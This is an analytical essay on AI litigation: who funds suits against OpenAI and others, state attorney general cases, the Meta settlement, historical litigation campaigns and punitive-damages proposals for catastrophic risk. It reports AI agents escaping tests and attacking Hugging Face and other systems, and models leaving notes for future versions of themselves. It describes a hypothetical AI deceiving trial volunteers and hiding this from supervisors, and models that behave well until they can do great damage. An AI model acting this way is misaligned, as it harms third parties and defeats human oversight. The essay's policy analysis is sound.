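OpenAI is also relying on the First Amendment in the federal litigation over the Florida State University shooting. One victim's widow replied that free speech cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The same distinction between speech and conduct helped Garcia. A court is less likely to see a free-speech problem in a claim about missing age checks than in a claim that the chatbot should not have expressed a particular idea. The plaintiffs in San Francisco therefore focus on features such as the model's memory, its imitation of empathy and its tendency to agree with users. They may find it hard to separate these features from the chatbot's words, since a jury will also hear those words.

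Section 230 covers what users post, so it looks like a weaker defence for a chatbot that writes its own answers. Character.AI did not rely on it when asking Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. A developer could still argue that its model mostly rearranges other people's writing, and no appeals court has settled the point.

These two defences worry a contingency-fee firm more than an ordinary dispute over evidence does. If an appeals court accepted either broadly, the firm could lose its whole group of cases, including those with the strongest facts. A funder who wants a precedent may want to bring a case because of the same uncertainty.

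### Which harms attract money?

Contingency-fee lawyers are also taking cases that don't involve suicide. McKool Smith's two clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over medical advice that allegedly led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Bernard and Hendrix list a proposed class action for a mother and her two children over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

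| Harm | Does it suit a contingency fee? |
|---|---|
| The death of a child | Yes. Juries sympathise with parents and can award millions for the loss |
| Lasting mental illness | Often, though causation is harder to prove and an adult may have agreed to arbitration |
| Physical injury after bad medical advice | Yes, if the injury is serious and the advice caused the delay |
| Misuse of many people's data | Only if a court lets one suit cover all of them |
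| An AI agent entering someone else's computer | Seldom, unless the owner suffers a large loss |
| Reckless testing that happens to hurt nobody | No. There is usually nothing to compensate |

The last two rows include conduct that may matter a great deal for the largest risks. Suppose a developer runs a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, as much as the death claim in the example. But 999 times out of a thousand, no victim has a claim, so a lawyer has no award to take a share of. Or suppose an agent escapes and a company spends $300,000 investigating. Even if the company were certain to win, a one-third fee would be $100,000, which won't pay for years of litigation over what the developer knew.

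Donors and nonprofits have started to pay for these cases instead. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their lawyers include LASST, which had sued OpenAI in its own name six weeks earlier, and the firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government health database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report and got around a paywall on Georgia's vote-count data.

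None of the institutions on that list is a plaintiff. Each could probably describe its own injury more easily than an advocacy group, but most of the losses seem small and a public body has other uses for its lawyers. The four nonprofits are asking for an injunction and no damages, so no lawyer can take the case for a share of the award. If the nonprofits win, the developers may have to pay their legal fees. Until then, somebody has to work for nothing or find donors. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over its testing, at public expense.

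The chatbot suits may still improve testing. The families claim that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, and if a court agreed, every developer would have a reason to test more before release. But the ruling would mostly encourage tests for the harms that the families suffered. A company with $2 million to spend on safety could use it to detect suicidal users or to stop its agents from escaping. If it expects lawsuits only over suicides, liability gives it more reason to spend the money on detecting suicidal users, even when stopping escapes would prevent more harm.

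## Can state attorneys general take the place of private plaintiffs?

A state attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer, can sue even when the case would earn a contingency-fee lawyer nothing. By early December 2026 at least ten states had sued OpenAI, most of them over its escaped agents as well as its chatbot. The states rely mainly on consumer-protection statutes, which forbid businesses to deceive consumers or treat them unfairly.

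### Why a state has less reason to wait

States have a milder free-rider problem than injured people do, because an attorney general is supposed to count what a precedent is worth to every resident of the state. In the test-case example, a lawsuit costs $4 million and is worth an average of $20,000 to each of a thousand later claimants. If 250 of them live in one state, they gain $5 million in total, so that state has reason to sue even if nobody else contributes. A state with only 50 gains $1 million and would do better to let a bigger state go first.

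A state also doesn't need a client with a large loss. Florida's consumer-protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of 5,000 users, the maximum would be $50 million, even if none of those users had a claim worth bringing. A company can therefore owe large penalties for a false statement about safety testing before its product hurts anyone. The arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms of use doesn't bind the state, because the state never agreed to those terms.

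Private plaintiffs usually have to wait for discovery to get documents, but many attorneys general can demand them before deciding whether to sue. Alabama did this after the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* ordered OpenAI to name everyone involved in the tests and every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of any model testing. It also demanded notes that the models had apparently left for future versions of themselves, and records of any loss the intrusion had caused to anyone. Alabama may therefore learn about damage that the victims haven't sued over. Private plaintiffs don't automatically benefit, because investigators usually keep such documents confidential unless the state sues.

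### The states' cases against OpenAI

Florida acted first, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into the Florida State University shooting in April 2026. The accused gunman had more than 200 conversations with ChatGPT before the attack, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. On June 1 Uthmeier filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. In Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), he accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to families as safe while it encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters. He relies only on Florida law and expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

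On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argued that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). No private plaintiff suing over a death has asked for anything so broad. Uthmeier will probably find the injunction hard to get, because it would require a judge in a rural Florida county to supervise research in San Francisco before any trial. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

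Other states began by asking questions. In June OpenAI confirmed that it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of attorneys general (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). In August Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding an explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states complained in their letter that OpenAI had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

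On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. The states share counsel, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They mainly claim that OpenAI promised safety without good grounds. As evidence they cite its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, guardrails that users can easily get around, and models released after too little testing. Idaho also wrote that OpenAI's recklessness had created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had built safety protections for children into ChatGPT. It also said it was reviewing other cases of misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

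Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A ruling for Iowa on that count might restrict the testing itself. If a state proves only that OpenAI misled people about its testing, the company can comply by promising less. California's attorney general has also sued over OpenAI's testing.

Even winning every consumer-protection claim would leave most of the tort questions open. A court could find that OpenAI lied about safety without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product, or how much care a developer owes to a stranger whose computer its agents attack. Florida's suit could settle more, because its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. A ruling on those counts by Florida's supreme court would also bind the federal judges hearing the families' cases over the university shooting, to the extent that those cases depend on Florida law. But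 if Florida won on consumer protection alone, no appeals court would need to rule on the other counts.

The Canadian province of British Columbia, where the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened, also sued OpenAI in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The province has sued an industry before, under a 2000 law that gave it a direct claim against tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that law in 2005. An American court could consider a Canadian ruling on OpenAI's duties but would not have to follow it.

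### Who pays the states' lawyers?

Iowa arranged its funding before the agents escaped. On April 29 Steven Blankinship, Bird's chief deputy, asked a state council to let the office hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for a contingency fee. He explained in the Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) that the claims in the case "have not been litigated to judgment in any court". He expected extensive discovery, expert witnesses, and legal questions that no court had answered.

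These features deter ordinary clients, but Iowa treated them as reasons to hire a firm on contingency, as states had done against the tobacco companies. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, gave a similar explanation in Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025). His consumer team has six or seven lawyers on a given day, and he said small states use contingency fees because they don't want to risk taxpayers' money.

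Blankinship left the firm's percentage to a separate agreement, but other states' contracts give an idea of the range. The figures below come from Bloomberg Law, a contract signed by the Indiana Attorney General, and a Miami Herald report on a firm's bid for unrelated work in Florida.

| Arrangement | The lawyers' share |
|---|---|
| Edelson's contracts with states over children's privacy and safety | Typically 20 percent |
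| District of Columbia settlement with Google, 2022 | $1.9 million of $9.5 million, or 20 percent |
| Texas settlement with Google, 2025 | Up to $371 million of $1.38 billion, or about 27 percent |
| Indiana contract | Nothing up to $2 million, then 25 percent |
| Bid for work in Florida | 20 percent up to $15 million, falling to 5 percent above $25 million |

A firm that takes 20 percent of the recovery, with a $4 million bill and a 40 percent chance of winning, needs a possible recovery of $50 million to break even. A small state's case may not be worth that much. If the firm can use nearly the same complaint and evidence in eight states, it needs only about $6.25 million from each, plus enough to cover the extra filings. Sharing counsel lets small states bring a case they might not have brought alone.

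Nash, Smoyer and colleagues (2020), in *Privatizing Public Enforcement*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, argued that a government's lawyer should be neutral and that paying the lawyer a share of the winnings removes that neutrality. A firm paid this way earns nothing from an injunction. Texas's settlement with Google did not require the company to change its business practices, but the outside firm stood to earn up to $371 million. Arizona said its primary purpose in hiring one firm on contingency was to enforce penalties and obtain damages (Arizona Attorney General, *Appointment of Outside Counsel for algorithmic health insurance denials investigation and litigation*, 2026).

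This is a fair criticism of some contracts, but it doesn't show that states would get better rules without outside lawyers. Without them, Nebraska might not sue at all. States can also reduce the conflict. Florida's statute, *Contingency fee agreements* (Florida Senate, 2023), requires the attorney general to find in writing, before agreeing to a contingency fee, that it is cost-effective and in the public interest. A sliding scale also gives the firm less reason to recommend giving up a safety requirement for a larger payment. Under the Florida bid, an extra $100 million at the top of a settlement would bring the firm $5 million, compared with $20 million under a flat 20 percent fee.

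Outside firms also influence which cases states bring. Douglas Gansler, a former attorney general of Maryland, told Bloomberg Law that law firms "always shop cases to the AGs". A firm paid from the recovery will presumably propose cases with wealthy defendants and large penalties.

### Which companies do elected officials sue?

Most attorneys general must also win elections. Six of the eight states that sued on October 14 were due to elect an attorney general on November 3, and seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans. They sued only OpenAI, which makes the best-known chatbot, and emphasized harm to children in their case. At a press conference, Bird quoted Altman's remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and replied that "we refuse to accept that" (Opsahl 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).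 OpenAI has asked the states for policies that cover the whole industry instead of one company.

A precedent set against OpenAI would still apply to less famous developers. The bigger problem is which claims attorneys general choose to bring. Voters know about teenage suicides, and about the Hugging Face intrusion because it made headlines. An attorney general has much less to gain from suing a little-known company over a reckless test that caused no incident. The October suits show, however, that elected officials will pursue dangerous testing once an incident has made it public.

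### What the states won from Meta

The social media cases are further along and show what states tend to accept. Two went to verdict or judgment in 2026. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the Los Angeles negligence case, the jury awarded $4.2 million in damages against Meta and $1.8 million against Google, according to Rossini (2026), *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*. New Mexico, suing under its consumer-protection law, won about $942 million from Meta, including a $567 million fund to repair harm to young people. The New Mexico judge ordered these payments but refused to make Meta restructure its products, partly out of concern for competition, according to the law professor Matthew Lawrence in Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*. Meta is challenging the results in both cases.

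On August 18 four states began a trial against Meta in Oakland, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children and of lying about the harm. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Its main obligations to teenage users, described in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), include:

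- a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during the school day
- no like counts and no cosmetic surgery filters
- an option to see a feed that Meta has not personalised
- checks by an independent auditor

Rossini estimates that the money is about 1 percent of Meta's expected revenue over the decade, and considers the design changes more important. The auditor will serve for only five years, and the time limits will also expire after five years unless Meta's rivals accept similar limits. An expert quoted in Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, says the audit reports will apparently be confidential. Infinite scrolling and personalised feeds, which critics consider the most addictive features, remain the default.

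The judge approved the settlement as a consent judgment the day Meta announced it (Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026)). A court can therefore enforce it against Meta, but it sets no precedent for anyone else. The settlement also ended the trial before the public could see all the evidence about what Meta knew.

### Why settle a strong case?

The states had reason to fear an appeal, because no US Supreme Court decision has accepted their theory that Section 230 and the First Amendment allow claims about a platform's design. Lawrence pointed out that Meta might have won on those grounds and left the states with nothing. A company can also agree to restrictions that a government might not be allowed to impose. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, speaking in the same discussion as Lawrence, thought the states had obtained more than their legislatures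 could have, because companies keep challenging child-safety laws under the First Amendment.

These are good reasons, and private plaintiffs settle too. In May, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first school district's federal test case before trial, although the companies had picked it to be tried first (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). But a state has more reason than one family to want a favourable precedent, and more to lose from a bad one.

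The settlement also gave the states influence over companies that were not part of it. About $5 billion of Meta's payment is due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable restrictions and payments, whether through settlements, through verified voluntary compliance or because a law requires it. This gives the states $5 billion more reason to pursue Meta's rivals, which Meta also wants bound by the same restrictions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the states would not be satisfied "until we address all of the problems in the entire industry" (OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026)). A similar clause could spread a safeguard among AI developers without a court ruling, but only if the other developers agreed to it or feared being sued next.

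Massachusetts obtained a precedent before it settled. Its attorney general sued Meta over Instagram's design in 2023. After a trial judge refused to dismiss the case, Meta appealed without waiting for a trial. On April 10, 2026, the state's highest court ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the claims (Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026)). The next month a trial judge applied that ruling to TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts' Addiction Claims* (2026). Massachusetts joined the August settlement, but the ruling still binds every court in the state.

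The Ninth Circuit's August decision makes that sequence less likely in federal court. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the court dismissed Meta's appeal because the company had to wait for a final judgment before appealing a Section 230 ruling. Plaintiffs benefit because a company can no longer delay discovery with an early appeal. But appeals courts then don't reach the Section 230 question until the case ends, and most cases settle first. The states settled with Meta 16 days after the decision. Meta has asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision.

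The Meta settlement may still help later plaintiffs in other ways. Lawrence expects companies to find it harder to tell a judge that age checks or time limits are impossible once Meta is using them. That could help plaintiffs who have to describe a safer design. But he also expects Meta to argue that complying with the settlement is enough. Although that argument would not bind a court, it might persuade a jury that a family is asking for too much.

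## How do the AI lawsuits compare with the three older campaigns?

For someone who wants the AI lawsuits to establish a legal rule, the civil rights and environmental campaigns are better models than the tobacco cases. The tobacco lawyers obtained money and documents but few precedents that helped smokers. Writers still usually compare the AI lawsuits with the tobacco cases, as The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* does.

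| Campaign | Who paid | What they wanted | Who the plaintiffs were | How defendants responded | Result | Years from first organised case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | NAACP members, plaintiffs and their communities, with some foundation money | An end to segregated education | Students and parents | Offered separate or partial alternatives, and appealed | A precedent, which a statute later helped to enforce | 19 (1935 to 1954) |
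| Environment | Private donors and foundations, later some losing defendants | Protection for places, wildlife and health | Residents and conservation groups | Disputed standing, and appealed | Precedents on who may sue, then statutes | 5 (1965 to 1970) |
| Tobacco | Mostly contingency-fee lawyers | Damages and fees; the states also wanted limits on marketing | Smokers and families, then states | Refused to settle for four decades | A settlement | 15 (1983 to 1998) |
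| AI | Contingency-fee lawyers, donors and taxpayers | Damages, penalties, safer products or a precedent, depending on who is paying | Families, injured users, nonprofits and states | Character.AI settled; OpenAI is mostly fighting | Private settlements so far | No binding ruling on liability after 2 (since October 2024) |

The last column depends heavily on where the count starts. The tobacco figure runs from the year three New Jersey firms agreed to share costs. Counting from the first smoker's suit would make it 44 years, and counting from Mississippi's suit would make it four. The environmental figure runs from the Storm King ruling to the Clean Air Act, but Congress was responding to much more than lawsuits. In the climate cases, environmental plaintiffs asked judges to create a liability rule and went 22 years without winning a judgment. Most AI plaintiffs are also asking judges for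 a new rule, so five years would be an optimistic estimate for them.

The people who paid for the civil rights cases got the ruling they wanted, and the tobacco lawyers eventually got the money they wanted. This pattern fits the economics of precedent, though three campaigns can't prove that the payer's aim decides the result. A campaign can turn a series of lawsuits into a rule only if it has a funder who values the rule, enough plaintiffs refuse to settle, similar harms recur, and the court's answer applies to the next case.

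### Who wants the rule enough to refuse the money?

The chatbot injury cases have funders who value a precedent, but it is seldom their top priority. The law firms bring many similar cases, so they can reuse a good ruling. For example, the outside firm in Kentucky's chatbot lawsuit also had a lead role in the opioid and social media litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. But such firms also profit from settlements. Edelson (2026) lists seven suits for Tumbler Ridge families among its AI cases, alongside a $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright class action against an AI company. The nonprofits that work with these firms want precedents more than the firms do, but the clients decide whether to settle.

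OpenAI will find it harder to settle with dozens of families than Character.AI did with a few. If each of the 33 plaintiffs in San Francisco independently had a one-in-twenty chance of refusing every offer, there would be an 82 percent chance of at least one holding out. But their decisions won't be independent, because companies often make a mass settlement conditional on nearly everyone accepting, so a family that holds out may cost the others their money. Even if a holdout wins at trial, the verdict sets no precedent unless OpenAI appeals.

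The plaintiffs in the lawsuits over escaped agents care much more about the rule. Tyler Whitmer of LASST told Lotz that he wants "legal mechanisms that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company. LASST and the four nonprofits that sued in November can refuse any settlement, but both suits rely on California's standing rules, so one decision by the state's supreme court could end them both. These plaintiffs also have to raise money for each new case, whereas a contingency-fee firm can use the winnings from one case to pay for the next.

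The states have secure standing and their own money, and more of them are suing. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. But Meta settled with 47 states at once, so having many state plaintiffs doesn't guarantee a ruling.

### Do the harms repeat?

Chatbot injuries are similar enough that California put 33 cases before one judge. National Law Review sees this as a sign that AI litigation has moved from isolated complaints to large-scale product cases. But each family still has to prove causation separately. Florida smokers had the *Engle* findings and still won only as many trials as they lost, so even a strong precedent might leave chatbot plaintiffs with about even odds at trial.

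The July intrusion into Hugging Face was unusual in its scale, but agents had escaped before. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, only 27 of which it had publicly disclosed (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That objection may be fair, but it also suggests that a ruling on how to contain agents would be useful against the whole industry.

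Most of these escapes will never reach a court, because they do too little damage. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, 2026) compared the AI disputes in US federal court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and found that the two differed widely. Which disputes federal courts decided depended less on where AI had caused harm than on which harms existing statutes covered. The study leaves out state courts, where most of the chatbot cases are, and cases that settled without an opinion, but its finding still applies well to the escaped agents.

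A litigation campaign needs a series of similar cases, which catastrophes can't provide. The NAACP won *Murray* in Maryland, lost its plaintiff in Missouri, and learned from both before it attacked public school segregation. If AI agents shut down a country's power grid, lawyers may have no earlier case like it to learn from. To establish a rule before a catastrophe, they have to bring cases over smaller failures with the same cause, such as a badly isolated test.

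### Will the answer fit the next case?

*Law Proofing the Future* and *Acting with AI*, both from 2026, disagree about how well ordinary tort law will cope with AI. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that courts need to adapt existing rules rather than write new ones. After a driverless car crash, for instance, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the user for careless use, as with any other machine. If that is right, a decision about one AI system should help in cases about others.

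*Acting with AI* (2026) is less optimistic. A negligent defendant is normally liable only for foreseeable harm, and nobody can foresee exactly what a language model will do. Anat Lior has suggested that courts ask more broadly whether it was foreseeable that a model would fail to do what its developer or user intended. *Acting with AI* accepts that this question helps show that somebody owed a duty of care. But it doesn't help a court divide the blame when a developer, a business customer and a user have each shaped what an agent did.

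The Hugging Face case mostly avoids this problem because OpenAI built the models, chose the safeguards and ran the test. That makes it a good first case for a plaintiff. For the same reason, a ruling might not help someone whose computer is damaged by an agent that a customer adapted and misused. Similarly, a ruling in the chatbot cases that a chatbot is a product would be useful in nearly every later case against the company that sells it, but less useful against a business that had modified it.

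### Would a ruling on a 2024 model govern a 2028 one?

Tobacco and civil rights lawyers could spend decades on the same questions because cigarettes and segregation laws changed slowly. AI models change too quickly for plaintiffs to do that. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model in the first eight coordinated cases, in May 2024. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 and apparently still have no trial date. If a trial ended in late 2027 and the appeal took two years, a binding ruling would arrive more than five years after the model's release.

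The kind of harm can change even faster. When Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, her case was mainly about what a chatbot had said to her son. Less than two years later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company for two and a half days, according to California's complaint.

An old ruling's relevance depends on what the court decided. *Greenman*, the 1963 product liability case, was about a power tool for home workshops, and courts have since applied its rule to all sorts of products. A ruling that a chatbot is a product, or that developers owe a duty to strangers whose computers their agents attack, could stay relevant just as long. But a finding that GPT-4o agreed with its users too readily would be of little use in a case about a model with a different design.

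Landes and Posner estimate that precedents lose up to 5 percent of their value a year. At 5 percent, a ruling would keep about 81 percent of its value after four years. AI changes a lot in that time, so a finding about one model might lose value faster. At a hypothetical loss of half its value every year, it would keep only about 6 percent.

For this reason, rules about conduct are a better target. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments, used a flawed test environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. None of these allegations depends on which model OpenAI was testing. If a court ruled that a company must isolate and watch any model it tests for hacking ability, the rule would also apply to a 2028 model, and a more capable model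 would presumably require more care.

The rules that last longest also tend to be vague. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tug owners did not generally fit them. The holding about radios is now of little use, but judges still cite the case for the principle that a whole industry can be careless. A rule that developers must test their models before release would likewise outlast every current model, but each new jury would have to decide how much testing was enough.

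The nonprofits' November suit goes further than California's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the development of superintelligence. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Such an order would not go out of date, but a trial judge is very unlikely to stop a whole industry based on a consumer-protection statute.

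Plaintiffs can sometimes get a narrow order much sooner. A San Francisco judge took about a week to order OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, but Florida's request to halt the development of new models was apparently still undecided after two months. Bad publicity can also work faster than a court. By late August OpenAI had said it was isolating its tests more strictly, limiting their internet access and adding monitoring, although nobody had sued it over the intrusion by then.

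### Where the comparison breaks down

Civil rights lawyers asked federal courts to interpret the Constitution, so *Brown* applied in every state at once. Most families suing AI developers are seeking damages under state law, so they would have to win state by state. Critics of the analogy also doubt that damages would change how these companies behave. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, reviewed nearly 100 court-ordered or negotiated remedies and concluded that companies seldom make lasting changes unless a court also orders them to change their conduct. They think a profitable company can absorb the payments.

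Four of the paper's eight authors work for Tech Justice Law, which sues AI developers and asks for court-ordered changes, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The tobacco settlement is partly a counterexample, because its payments raised cigarette prices and people smoked less. The developer in the opening example also saves money by buying the safeguard, however rich it is. Damages fail when they cover too little of the harm, which is likely when many victims can't sue. An injunction is more useful in those cases, and the plaintiffs suing over escaped agents are already asking for one.

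AI developers are also fewer and richer than the school boards the NAACP sued. A ruling against them should be easier to enforce, since *Brown* required action in thousands of school districts and the November suit names only five developers. But the tobacco companies were few and rich too, and they used their money to exhaust almost every plaintiff for forty years. An AI developer could exhaust the plaintiffs with weak cases and pay generously to settle the strong ones, which would be worse for precedent than the tobacco companies' refusal to pay anyone.

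The strongest objection is that AI also has benefits. Cigarettes had few, and the courts gave segregation's supposed benefits no weight. But California says in its own complaint that AI could lead to scientific breakthroughs, help the economy grow and defend against cyberattacks. A liable developer pays for the harm, but its customers keep much of the benefit, so too much liability could discourage useful products.

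Negligence law can account for this by counting lost benefits as part of a precaution's cost. The safeguard in the example costs $2 million a year and prevents $4.5 million of harm. If it also delayed features worth $1 million to customers, it would still be worth having. If the delayed features were worth $3 million, its full cost would be $5 million, and omitting it would not be negligent. This reasoning is a strong argument against freezing all new models, but a much weaker one against a properly isolated test.

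The environmental cases are the closest match because power stations and refineries, like AI, are useful. In the Storm King case, the court made the regulator consider the plant's effect on the mountain and whether there was a better way to supply New York, but it did not forbid Consolidated Edison to generate electricity.

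## Would enough precedents control the largest AI risks?

Suppose somebody paid for every useful test case, and appeals courts ruled that AI developers must pay for harm they carelessly cause. Developers would then have good reason to prevent injuries like those in the chatbot cases, but much less reason to prevent a disaster that cost more than they own.

### Harm that no developer can pay for

Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, for example by helping terrorists start a pandemic. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, a court can't collect more than that, so the developer expects to pay $1 billion on average. The other $9 billion of expected harm falls on other people, regardless of precedent. A safeguard that removed the risk for $2 billion would be well worth it for society, but the developer would lose money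 on average by installing it.

A defendant that can't pay what a court could award is judgment-proof. The term usually describes somebody like an uninsured driver, but a large enough catastrophe would make any company judgment-proof. If the disaster left no working courts, or no survivors, the developer would pay none of the $10 billion. Judges may also stop well short of bankrupting a company. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair or bad for society.

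A developer that has caused a disaster may then take more risks. Ramakrishnan points out that a company awaiting a ruinous judgment has little left to lose. Its best chance of survival may be to race ahead with a more dangerous model and hope to earn enough to pay the damages.

### Paying for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed collecting the missing money from developers before any catastrophe (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He wants courts to treat training and deploying unpredictable, hard-to-control models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite. Developers would then be strictly liable for the resulting harm. He also wants courts to award punitive damages, meaning money beyond compensation, in smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

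*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives a worked example. An AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. The plaintiffs would split $2 billion in punitive damages, so each would collect $20 million on top of the $100,000.

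The example doesn't say how likely the accident itself was. If the developer had thought there was a one-in-a-hundred chance of such an accident, the prospect of a $2 billion award would have added only $20 million to its expected costs. Weil's formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can correct for this:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation. CT is the total harm the developer should have expected from accidents small enough to compensate. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of the $10 million accident, CT is $100,000. Leaving the last fraction aside, each plaintiff would collect $2 billion, and all hundred would collect $200 billion. Since the accident has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening, the developer's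 expected payment is $2 billion, which is the right amount. Weil also describes CT as the harm the system has actually done, but that definition would again produce the smaller award.

The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. Suppose some precautions would halve the plaintiff's expected injury. If they would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would cut that risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable injuries. The people deceived by the clinical-trial system would therefore collect more than somebody injured by an ordinary software error, and a developer couldn't avoid most of the bill by fixing only minor faults.

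The developer worth $1 trillion had $9 billion of uncharged risk. To charge for all of it, a court has to divide the $9 billion by the chance of a revealing accident.

| Chance of a revealing accident | Award needed | What the developer can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $90 billion | All of it |
| 1 in 100 | $900 billion | All of it, with $100 billion left |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9 trillion | $1 trillion, which leaves $8 billion of expected harm uncharged |

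If revealing accidents are rare, then, the proposal runs into the limit it was meant to avoid, and sooner when the developer has less money. A company able to pay only $100 billion would owe $990 billion after an accident with a one-in-a-hundred chance. A developer that has just paid $900 billion out of $1 trillion may also be desperate enough to take the gamble that Ramakrishnan fears.

### Will there be warnings?

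Weil said on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that his method works only if an accident that reveals the danger is very likely before a catastrophe. The accident doesn't have to happen, because a developer that expects to pay for one will try to prevent it. But a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give no warning. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely.

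The July intrusion into Hugging Face shows that some dangerous behaviour is discovered early. Suppose a jury found that OpenAI's test had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm and a one-in-ten chance of the kind of escape that occurred. If the company could pay at most $1 trillion, the expected harm beyond its ability to pay would be $9 million. Dividing that by the one-in-ten chance of an escape gives a punitive award of $90 million. A lawyer's one-third fee would be $30 million, several times the $4 million cost of the test case in the earlier example. Hugging Face might have been more willing to bring a claim like that.

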